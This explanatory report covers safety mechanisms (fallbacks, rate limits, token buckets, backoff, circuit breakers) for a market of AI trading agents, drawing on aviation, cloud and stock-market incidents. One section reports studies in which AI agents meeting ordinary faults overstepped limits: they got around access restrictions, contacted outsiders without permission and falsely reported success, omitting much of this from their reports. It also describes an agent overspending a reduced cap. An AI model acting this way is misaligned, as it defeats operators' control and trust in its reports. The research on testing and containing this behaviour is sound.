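On 29 September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided head-on over the Amazon. According to *B738 / E135, en-route, Mato Grosso Brazil, 2006*, all 154 people on the 737 died, while the Legacy's crew managed to land. Both aircraft were at about 37,000 feet. The Legacy's flight plan had called for it to descend to 36,000 feet earlier, but controllers had not told its crew to do so. The crew had also accidentally switched off the transponder, so the aircraft's reported altitude vanished from the radar displays. Controllers assumed the Legacy had descended and did not check.

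The displays made the mistake easier because, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted in its *US Detailed Comments*, they substituted a rough height estimate from air defence radar that happened to fit the assumed descent for a time. The Legacy's pilots were misled as well. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) explains that they could still hear Portuguese radio traffic from other aircraft, which hid their loss of contact with the ground. It also quotes the NTSB's criticism that the regulations for lost communication "do not specify criteria for determining when this condition is met".

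Nothing triggered the fallback. Even if both sides had recognised the failure, they might have expected different procedures. Code7700's *case study emb 135bj n600xl & gol 1907*, written for pilots, warns that the US procedures for lost communication differ from the international ones. Under the US altitude rule, a pilot cleared to 37,000 feet stays at least that high. The current international rule for airspace without radar requires the pilot to change to the flight-plan level after 20 minutes, even if that is lower. Two well-designed fallbacks can cause a collision if each side follows a different one.

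The US outages of 2025 exposed another gap. In April, the radar and radios serving Newark airport failed together. AOPA's *The problem with lost com procedures*, by an airline pilot whose flight had to divert, points out that the FAA wrote its procedures for one aircraft with a broken radio, not for a control centre that loses contact with dozens of aircraft at once. Several of them might have the same planned arrival time and begin their approaches together, and the controllers, having lost contact, could not clear a path for them. The FAA, airlines and pilots' unions were working on a new procedure.

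Failures on the ground evidently recur. In November 2026 a fault in the US air traffic communications network grounded many flights, and iefimerida's *Καμπανάκι για την ασφάλεια των αερομεταφορών και στην Ελλάδα* (2026) reports a similar but much smaller fault in Greece that January. The equivalent in the wholesale market would be a breakdown of the market company's message service. All 500 agents would lose their partners at once, so the fallback has to specify different retry times for different agents and a second route for urgent offers.

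### AI agents that meet harmless faults

Pilots learn the lost-communication rules before they need them, but current AI agents often improvise when they meet a fault. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page, and then introduced one of seven ordinary faults. Nobody attacked the agents or gave them harmful instructions. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5, and the rest used other models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

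In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault, or about 65 per cent, the agent took or planned an unsafe action of medium or high severity. Some agents searched far beyond the task, tried to get around access restrictions, contacted outsiders without permission or reported success they had not achieved. The agents left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the researchers found one case of medium severity and none of high severity.

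| Fault | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|--|--|
| Website refuses requests because there have been too many | 91.7% |
| File requires higher access rights | 89.4% |
| File missing | 80.6% |
| No permission to read a file | 80.0% |
| Web page missing | 69.5% |
| Only part of a page arrives | 14.4% |
| Missing software component | 10.6% |

The top row matters most for interaction crises, because an agent receives the message "too many requests" when it hits a rate limit. An agent that treats that refusal as an obstacle to get around may do more harm than the requests would have done.

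Instructing the models to reason for longer did not make unsafe behaviour less common. Stopping agents after three steps would have prevented about 70 per cent of the unsafe runs but also cut off half of the successful fault-free ones. Stopping them after ten would have prevented 20 per cent and cut off 11 per cent.

The 65 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers chose the faults, gave some agents very broad access to the computer, and counted plans and failed attempts as well as completed acts. A language model did most of the classification, although human experts agreed with it on 96.5 per cent of the behaviours they checked. However, each run contained a single fault, while a crisis would probably bring several at once.

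*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the scenarios with GPT-5.4 and a single agent system. It counted only unsafe acts that the agent completed, which partly explains why its figure for refused requests is much lower. Without defences, unsafe behaviour occurred in 10 of the 12 runs with a missing page (83.3 per cent) and 2 of the 18 runs in which the website refused further requests (11.1 per cent).

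Before a task begins, the researchers' own safeguard, RATION, derives firm rules from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, and lists the tools that similar tasks have needed. It also records how many actions and how much text those tasks usually involved, and sets a threshold that 95 per cent of them stayed below. A program outside the language model blocks any action that breaks a firm rule. If the agent crosses a threshold, the program holds its next action and prompts it to reread the request and reconsider. The agent may propose the action again, and the threshold then rises by half.

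With RATION, the agent completed no unsafe acts in either scenario and still finished every fault-free task. The best of the six other defences left 3 unsafe runs out of 12 when the page was missing. But zero unsafe runs in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 per cent, and zero in 18 with up to about 15 per cent. The test also did not measure whether agents did anything useful after a fault.

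This approach is especially attractive because it needs records only of normal work, not of crises. The company that runs the wholesale market could find out how many messages an ordinary purchase takes and hold any negotiation that goes far beyond that. The next step should be stricter than RATION's, because an agent that can propose the same action again may persist. After one reconsideration, the program should move the pair to fixed offers.

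Neither study tested an agent whose partner was another company's agent, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The results still give good reason to put the fallback in an ordinary program rather than rely on an instruction telling the agent to stay calm when a partner goes silent.

### Provoking the fallback on purpose

A partner may gain by behaving strangely. Suppose the fallback fixes the price at the last one both sides confirmed, $200, and the market price then falls to $180. A seller can trigger the fallback with a few garbled messages and keep selling at $200. At two orders a minute from one buyer, this earns the seller an extra $2,400 an hour. A rival could also disrupt the messages between two other companies just to cost them money.

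Computer security has the same problem with downgrade attacks, in which an attacker interferes with the opening messages between two computers so that they use an older, weaker kind of encryption. The simpler protocol must therefore keep the identity checks and spending limits of the normal one. It can offer fewer choices, but it must never grant a permission that the normal protocol would refuse.

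The best defence against a partner that triggers the fallback on purpose is to ensure it gains nothing by doing so. The fallback price could be the lower of the last confirmed price and the market's published price, and the buyer could take its routine orders to other sellers until normal trade resumes. Because a rival might send false messages posing as the seller, the buyer should check through a second channel, such as the market company, before it switches to the fallback. The partner has to know the fallback in detail but need not know the exact trigger, which operators can vary slightly from agent to agent.

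Operators should also count how often each pair switches to fixed offers. If an honest partner causes one switch a month on average, and faults are independent, three in a day would happen by chance only about once a year across all 500 agents. A third switch in a day is therefore a good reason to keep the pair on fixed offers until a person has looked at the messages. Air traffic controllers similarly accommodate a silent aircraft without trusting it. Under an FAA notice, they are to regard the activity as suspicious after five minutes without contact and report it to a supervisor.

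Fining every partner that triggers a fallback would be a mistake, because a seller in the market that expected a fine for announcing a fault would have a reason to carry on as if nothing were wrong. IFATCA reports that some pilots and airlines have faced demands to pay for the military jets sent to intercept their silent aircraft, and pilots' representatives fear that such demands discourage crews from acknowledging a radio failure. The company can instead exempt prompt announcements from fines and reserve penalties for partners that repeatedly profit from their own faults.

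## Rate limits, spending caps and delays

A rate limit works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, so its designer needs to know very little about the crisis. By contrast, an agent can switch to a fallback protocol only after something has shown that its partner is misbehaving.

### The most that agents can spend before someone stops them

The designer can calculate the worst case from four numbers:

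exposure = agents × orders per minute × value per order × minutes until stopped

Exposure is the most money that the agents can commit before people stop them. The company that runs the wholesale market knows how many agents it has and what a typical order is worth. It can cap the number of orders per minute and use a drill to measure how long its staff take to stop the agents. The loss will usually be smaller than the exposure, because buyers wanted some of the goods and suppliers may take others back.

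Suppose that the staff need 15 minutes to notice a panic, decide what to do and stop all 500 agents, and that the agents' software can place up to 60 orders a minute at $200 each.

| Limit | Orders a minute from all agents | Exposure after 15 minutes |
|--|--|--|
| None | 30,000 | $90 million |
| 4 orders a minute per agent | 2,000 | $6 million |
| The same, plus 1,500 a minute for the whole market | 1,500 | $4.5 million |
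| 4 a minute per agent, with orders taking effect after 10 minutes | 2,000 | $6 million, of which $2 million is beyond recall |

In the last row, only the orders from the first five minutes have taken effect when the stop comes. The staff can still cancel the other $4 million.

The limit for each agent is twice its normal rate of 2 orders a minute, because a single buyer can easily have a busy day. The limit for the whole market can be closer to normal, at one and a half times the usual 1,000 orders a minute, because busy buyers are usually offset by quiet ones. By the same formula, if the only limit is 4 orders a minute per agent, each extra minute before the stop adds $400,000.

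A limit on the number of orders does not restrict their value, so the market company also needs a maximum order value or a limit on the total dollar value of orders.

Rate limits also miss slow harm. An agent that places 3 orders a minute all day never reaches the limit of 4, but over eight hours it spends $96,000 more than usual. Normal spending is $192,000 a day, so a daily cap of $220,000 would limit the excess to $28,000. The cap would also stop the agent from buying anything for the last two hours of the day, so the agent's operator should get a warning well before it takes effect.

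The program that enforces a cap has to check it at every order. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent authorized to spend $20,000. Its operator cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. They also doubt that voluntary restraint can protect a shared resource, because operators that hold their agents back lose out to those that don't. The same competition would discourage operators from setting strict limits, so the market company should enforce at least one limit itself.

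### Token buckets

A strict limit of 4 orders a minute would obstruct a factory that needs twelve different parts for one repair. Software engineers often handle such bursts with the token bucket algorithm:

1. Each agent has a "bucket", a counter that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, such as 20.
2. A program adds tokens at a steady rate, here 4 a minute, and discards any that do not fit.
3. Each order uses up one token.
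4. When the bucket is empty, the program refuses further orders until another token arrives.

An agent that starts with a full bucket can place at most 20 + 4t orders in t minutes. It can order all twelve parts for the repair at once, but it can't sustain more than 4 orders a minute.

An allowance of 20 orders lets one agent spend only $4,000, but it lets 500 agents spend $2 million. Nearly all of this would be available at the start of a panic, because agents that normally place 2 orders a minute receive tokens faster than they use them, so their buckets are usually full. The agents could spend it within seconds. The allowance would raise the exposure over 15 minutes from $6 million to $8 million.

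A bucket of 5 tokens would cut the combined burst to $500,000. The factory could then order five of its parts immediately and the other seven over the next two minutes, a delay that would rarely matter. The market company can also keep one bucket for the whole market, with a burst allowance of 500 orders. The agents together could then spend only $100,000 beyond the steady rate, however many tokens they had saved.

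Tokens can also stand for dollars. A bucket that gains $800 a minute allows four orders a minute at the usual price of $200, but only about one if prices triple.

### When refused orders come back

A limit does not remove the demand behind the orders. If every agent tries to place 4 orders a minute, the market-wide limit blocks 500 orders a minute. If the market company queued these, 7,500 orders worth $1.5 million would be waiting after 15 minutes. The limit had reduced exposure by exactly that amount, and suppliers would fill the orders after the panic unless someone cancelled them. Refusing an order outright is safer because the agent then has to decide again whether it needs the goods.

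However, the agent may send the order again or look for a way around the refusal, as some agents did in the experiments with harmless faults. Repeated attempts can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. Huang (2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests fail, the senders try again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still too high, so requests keep failing and the senders keep retrying. A search of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 failures that sustained themselves in a similar way.

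Padhi (2026) warns in *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* that AI agents increase the risk of retry storms, because they may all retry at the same time even when each one responds to a fault exactly as designed.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the sender doubles its waiting time after each failure. Suppose confirmations in the wholesale market stop for ten minutes while the agents continue to place new orders. If the agents resend every unanswered order every 10 seconds, messages arrive at 60 times the normal rate by the end of the outage. Waiting 10 seconds, then 20, then 40 and so on keeps the rate to about six times normal.

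If agents that failed at the same moment only double their waiting times, they will keep retrying together, since they all wait 10 seconds and then all wait 20. Each agent should therefore retry at a random moment within its waiting period. If 500 agents each pick a random moment within the same 40 seconds, the market receives an average of 12.5 messages a second instead of 500 at once.

One of Google Cloud's systems lacked this precaution when it failed on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's incident report, describes a fault in Service Control, the system that checks whether customers' requests are authorised and within their quotas. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the system worldwide. Engineers finished switching off the faulty part within 40 minutes, and smaller regions began to recover.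 But in some larger regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google called this a "herd effect" and acknowledged that the tasks did not use exponential backoff with random variation. Engineers had to limit how fast new tasks started and send some traffic to other databases. One large region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully.

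The crash began in code that Google had added for extra quota checks, so the system that enforced limits caused the outage. Google decided that if such a check failed in future, requests should go through without it. If the wholesale market's limiter failed, letting every order through would remove the limit, while refusing every order would stop trade. But if a program at each operator also holds its agent to 4 orders a minute, the market company can let orders through when its own limiter fails, and the exposure is still only $6 million.

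Backoff can also delay recovery. An agent that has reached a wait of 320 seconds may not discover for another five minutes that the market is working again. Urgent orders therefore need a maximum wait, perhaps one minute, and should be few enough that their retries cannot overload anything.

### Urgent orders and extra accounts

If the agents try to place 2,000 orders a minute and the market accepts 1,500, a quarter of the orders fail. If the market rejects orders at random, about 25 of the 100 urgent orders placed each minute will fail. A separate token bucket for urgent orders prevents routine purchases from using up the urgent orders' share. Cancellations and status checks should not use tokens, because a limit that counted every message could stop buyers from undoing their mistakes.

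Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had to make similar choices during an outage on 20 October 2025. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a system managing AWS's physical servers had so much work to catch up on that tasks timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the system had caught up. The limits also prevented many customers from starting new virtual servers, and engineers began to relax them only at 11:23, as other parts of the service recovered. AWS also slowed background jobs in Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

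AWS then planned two new limits. One will vary with the length of the queue, so that a system accepts less work as it falls behind. The other will restrict how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. During the outage, false alarms had led these automatic checks to take working equipment out of service. The wholesale market could likewise limit how many suppliers its fraud software may suspend in an hour without a person's approval, which would reduce the harm from false alarms without anyone having to know in advance which ones are false.

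A limit on each account gives operators a reason to open more accounts. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents then on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. A buyer with 90 accounts in the wholesale market could place 360 orders a minute without breaking the limit of 4 per account. The market-wide limit would still hold, but honest operators might get a smaller share of it. If one operator opened 500 accounts and the company divided the 1,500 orders equally among accounts, every other operator's allowance would fall from 3 orders a minute to about 1.5, which is less than its normal trade.

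The company can prevent this by setting limits for each operator instead of each account, with higher limits for large buyers that can show they need them. To do so, it has to know which accounts belong to the same operator. Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent's identity to the person or organisation behind it. No widely trusted body yet issues such identities across the open internet, but a market with a membership list can at least check who is applying.

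### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US law requires limits of this kind in stock markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC knew that automated trading could turn a small error into a very large one, and it could write the rule without predicting which program would fail.

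On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, the broker Knight Capital built up positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to the firm's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. An old program on that server no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after other parts of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as filled. The router sent millions of orders to the market in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of $3.15 billion in others.

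Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit did not stop any orders. Over those 45 minutes, Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

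Knight relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but could not quickly find its source. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the fault spread to them.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. It had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices, but it corrected only the system involved. It already had automatic stops for some of one trading group's strategies, so it evidently knew how to build them.

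Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows that a rule gives little protection if a firm can decide that it complies without checking whether its limits can stop an order. It does not show that the rule was useless, since nobody hears about the errors that other brokers' limits stopped.

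For the wholesale market, the position of the limit matters as much as its size. The limit has to apply after every program that can create or resend an order. An operator repeats Knight's mistake if it caps its language model's decisions but not the program that resends unanswered orders. The market company should also check each order as it arrives, instead of relying on operators to certify their own controls.

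### What delays cost honest users

Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The delays would give suppliers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and could slow the feedback between agents. They also suggest clearance periods, during which operators can still withdraw from a deal their agents have agreed. In their example of an agent that overspent its reduced limit, a clearance period would have helped the operator.

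Extra time helps only if someone uses it to act. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the faulty code between 8:01 and when the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. A ten-minute delay in the wholesale market would also be useless unless an alarm reached someone with the authority to cancel orders.

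A delay could make some feedback worse. Suppose one supplier cuts its price and every buying agent switches to it. Normally the supplier's agent would see the orders arrive and raise the price, and some buyers would go elsewhere. If orders took ten minutes to reach it, 10,000 could be on their way before the price changed. The market company should therefore publish the number of orders waiting for each supplier, so that agents can respond before those orders take effect.

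The delay burdens honest users every day. A factory can usually wait ten minutes for a routine part, but prices may change in that time. If buyers are free to cancel, they can place the same order with three suppliers and keep the cheapest, and suppliers will charge more to cover the risk. At 1,000 orders a minute over 250 eight-hour trading days, an extra cent per order would cost buyers $1.2 million a year.

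If every agent doubled its orders, the unwanted half would come to $3 million in 15 minutes. A ten-minute delay would let staff cancel $2 million of it. The delay would cost $1.2 million a year, so under the break-even rule it would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a panic were above 60 per cent.

A narrower delay is much easier to justify. Suppose an agent's usual 2 orders a minute take effect at once, and only orders beyond that have to wait. In a panic, the staff could still cancel the same $2 million. If only 2 per cent of orders exceed the usual rate on ordinary days, the cost falls to $24,000 a year and the break-even chance to 1.2 per cent. Urgent orders can skip the delay within their own small allowance. A modest fee for cancelling a delayed order would discourage buyers from reserving goods they do not intend to buy. The market company would need to waive the fee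 when its own staff cancel orders in an emergency.

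## Circuit breakers: what trips them, what they halt and how activity resumes

If panic buying starts in the wholesale market, a rate limit of 1,500 orders a minute still lets 1,500 through every minute until somebody intervenes. A circuit breaker might instead block all but urgent orders for 15 minutes. Its designer has to choose which quantity it monitors, what level trips it, how much activity it halts and how activity resumes.

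The table compares the US stock market's circuit breakers with the design that Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) tested in a system of AI components.

| Choice | US stock market | AI component |
|--|--|--|
| Quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Failures of the component |
| Level | 7%, 13% and 20% | 5 failures in 30 seconds |
| What halts | Trading in all shares and share options | Requests to that component |
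| Resuming | After 15 minutes, or the next day if the fall reaches 20% | After 30 seconds |

A circuit breaker should measure something that no single participant can move much. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms, supports using an index of 500 companies rather than the price of any one traded product. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the price of a large fund that tracks the index from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second. The index itself is much harder to move, but one company calculates it, and in 2021 there was no fully independent backup. For the same reasons, the wholesale market's breaker should use total orders or prices across many suppliers, and the market company should run a second counter on separate software.

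The breaker should count attempted orders rather than accepted ones, and count a resent order only once. If a rate limit holds accepted orders to 1,250 a minute, a breaker that trips when accepted orders exceed 1,250 a minute will never trip, even if agents are trying to place 5,000.

### Closed, open and half-open

Paul and Nandy based their design on a pattern that software engineers have used for years, and they credit the pattern to Michael Nygard and Martin Fowler. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed.

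- Closed: requests pass as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker refuses requests immediately and returns a prepared answer, so that nobody waits for a component that is down.
- Half-open: after a cool-down, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

Suppose the wholesale market uses such a breaker for each supplier. Five failures in 30 seconds would be a poor trigger because suppliers differ in size. A supplier that receives four orders in 30 seconds could never trip it, while one that receives 500, of which 1 per cent normally fail, would average five failures and trip it repeatedly. A trigger based on the share of orders that fail works better, such as 20 per cent of at least 20 orders.

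The breaker should also belong to the market company rather than to each buying agent. If 500 agents each had their own, with the same cool-down, they could all send a trial order to a struggling supplier at the same moment. One shared breaker needs only a handful of trtrial orders, because a supplier that still fails half its orders has about a 3 per cent chance of completing five in a row. But a supplier that can process five orders may collapse again under its full load, so the breaker should restore orders in steps, perhaps to 10 per cent of the usual number, then 25, then 50.

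### Setting the trigger from normal variation and tolerable loss

For a breaker that covers the whole market, the designer starts with ordinary trade. Suppose orders average 1,000 a minute with a standard deviation of 50, which measures how far a typical minute strays from the average, and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected number of false trips in a year is then

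minutes in the year × chance that a normal minute exceeds the trigger

A trigger of 1,150 is three standard deviations above the average, and 0.135 per cent of minutes exceed it. If the market never closes, a year has 525,600 minutes, so the breaker would trip falsely about 710 times a year. At 1,250, it would trip falsely about once in nearly seven years. A market open for 250 eight-hour days a year would have less than a quarter as many false trips at either level.

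The tolerable loss limits how high the trigger can be set. A panic that stays just below the trigger does not trip the breaker, so people have to notice it. If the market company's staff need ten minutes to do so, the loss is the number of excess orders per minute times $200 times ten.

| Trigger, orders a minute | False trips a year | Unwanted spending in ten minutes just below the trigger |
|--|--|--|
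| 1,150 | 710 | $300,000 |
| 1,200 | 17 | $400,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.15 | $500,000 |
| 1,300 | 0.0005 | $600,000 |

If buyers can survive a loss of $500,000, the trigger can be no higher than 1,250. It must also be at least about 1,231 if the company accepts one false trip a year, so any level between the two will work.

A fast panic is easier to catch. If every agent doubles its orders, a breaker that counts orders in each clock minute trips within 75 seconds, after at most $250,000 of unwanted spending. A breaker that keeps a running count of the past 60 seconds trips after 15 seconds and $50,000, but it is also more likely to trip by accident.

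Real demand will produce many more false trips than the table suggests, mainly because agents influence one another and share models, news and data. If 500 agents each placed an average of 2 orders a minute, independently at random, the standard deviation of total orders per minute would be about 32. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of agents, on a scale where 1 means perfect lockstep, would raise it to about 77. The breaker set at 1,250 would then trip more than 300 times a year.

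Demand also varies by hour and season, and grows over time. If average demand rose by 10 per cent and the standard deviation stayed at 50, a trigger of 1,250 would be only three standard deviations above the new average, and false trips would increase from one in seven years to 710 a year. A product recall or port closure can also push demand in some minutes far beyond what a bell curve predicts. The company should therefore base the trigger on its own records, compare each minute with the same hour in previous weeks, and recalculate the level often.

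Sometimes no trigger level keeps both false trips and losses within acceptable limits. With a standard deviation of 77, limiting false trips to one a year requires a trigger of about 1,358, but the tolerable loss allows a maximum of 1,250. The company could train its staff to respond in seven minutes instead of ten, which would keep losses tolerable with a trigger of 1,358. Or it could require two busy minutes in a row. In the original example, two consecutive minutes above 1,150 would occur by chance only about once a year if minutes were independent. They usually aren't, because busy minutes tend to cluster, but the rule still filters out isolated spikes, though it delays the trip by a minute.

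### The US stock market from 1988 to 2012

Stock exchanges have been adjusting such levels for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that exchanges should plan coordinated halts, because otherwise they would face "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted the first breakers in 1988. They could study the crash but had no experience of a planned halt across all markets, and they have changed the levels substantially three times since.

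| Rules from | First level | Second level | Third level |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%): one hour | 400 points (19%): two hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): one hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to one hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. Share prices had risen so much that 350 points was now only 4.54 per cent, a fall the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes and tripped the second level, closing the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out, the danger the halts were meant to address. The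 MWCB Working Group adds that the two levels were so close together, and the second so drastic, that the rules may have encouraged selling after the first halt.

The exchanges replaced points with percentages and set the levels much higher. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent, short of the new first level of 10 per cent, and rebounded within minutes. Trading would have continued even if the Dow had reached that level, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The 2012 revision lowered the levels, allowed 15-minute halts until 3:25 p.m. and switched from the Dow to the broader S&P 500.

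The trigger levels proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010, and the current ones lie in between. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators had little guidance and relied largely on "intuition and trial and error". A company setting the first breaker for a market of AI agents will have even less guidance, so it should make the level easy to change.

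### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 rules first halted the market in March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They halted it four times in eight trading days, each time at the first level, a 7 per cent fall.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|--|--|--|--|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
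| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, although the main futures exchange had to halt trading manually about a minute later. After each halt, exchanges reopened each share with an auction, collecting orders and finding a single price for them. Every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The Working Group also found that price quotes fluctuated less after reopening, and concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm.

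Its members had an interest in that conclusion because they were assessing rules that they had adopted or traded under. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, wrote the study at the SEC's request, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is also weak. Three of them came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, and the Working Group notes that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so prices might have settled just as much without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that, relative to a comparison group, prices fluctuated more right after trading resumed and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest.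 It concludes that the halts helped on balance. Chen, however, told Vereckey that the data show no obvious dysfunction as the market approached the halts, so it would probably have been fine without them.

### China's four days with a breaker

China's regulators, like the American designers of 1988, had a recent crash to study when they introduced a breaker. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, had fallen 45 per cent between June and August 2015. They consulted the public for two weeks in September, announced the rules on 4 December and put them into force on 1 January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent would end it for the day.

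Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the first level at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day, and the second within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January, they report, it reached the first level at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from the following day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

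A spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts told Reuters that its trigger levels were too low and too close together. The American market had both problems in 1997. China's first level was lower than the American 7 per cent, although Chinese share prices normally fluctuate more.

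### Does a known halt level attract the market?

After 4 January, Chinese investors knew that the market could close soon after a 5 per cent fall, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. If enough people rush to sell, they push prices down to the level that closes the market. This is the magnet effect, and economists disagree about how often it occurs.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker, in which two groups of investors disagree about the future value of a share. An early draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains the mechanism. The optimists normally borrow money to buy more shares, and sell some if the news turns bad. They cannot sell during a halt, so debt becomes dangerous. As the price nears the halt level, they sell early to reduce their debts, and only the pessimists are willing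 to hold the shares they sell. Even without panic, the price then falls faster, fluctuates more and becomes more likely to reach the halt level.

To test the model, Chen and his co-authors used trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. They measured how far the market was from the nearest halt level at each moment, which gave them far more data than the few halts alone would have. When the market was closer to that level, prices fluctuated more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, but prices tend to be volatile during steep falls with or without a breaker, so the pattern alone does not prove that the breaker caused it.

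*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, offers evidence against a magnet effect, though the federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers. It reports that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It argues that the index's lows, such as 6.07 per cent on 11 March and 12.18 per cent on 16 March, were unconnected with the triggers. But the magnet effect concerns how fast a market approaches a trigger, and on 16 March the market reached 7 per cent one second after opening. Only the halt of 18 March, which followed two hours of falling prices, gave traders much time to react as the market neared the trigger.

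Studies of the Chinese halts also conflict. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of share trading and found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared each level that triggered a halt. The effect was larger for the level that closed the market for the day. Jian and colleagues studied index futures and found that sudden price jumps became more likely near the level, but the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not change. Nearness to the level made no difference in a period without the breaker when the index moved far enough to have tripped one. This is some of the best evidence that the breaker itself caused the effect. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed price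 adjustment and contributed to volatility. However, a 2016 study by Hao, listed in Sifat and Mohamad's *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020), found no magnet effect in the same market.

All these studies rely on the same two days of halts, so even thirty million observations are evidence about only one panic. A survey by Sifat and Mohamad covers 33 studies from many countries, of which 21 found a magnet effect, but most of them looked at limits on single shares. Sifat and Mohamad see no consensus, partly because researchers rarely know what would have happened without the breaker. A magnet effect seems likely where levels are tight and close together and the halt is long, as in China, but it is still unclear whether the American breaker has one.

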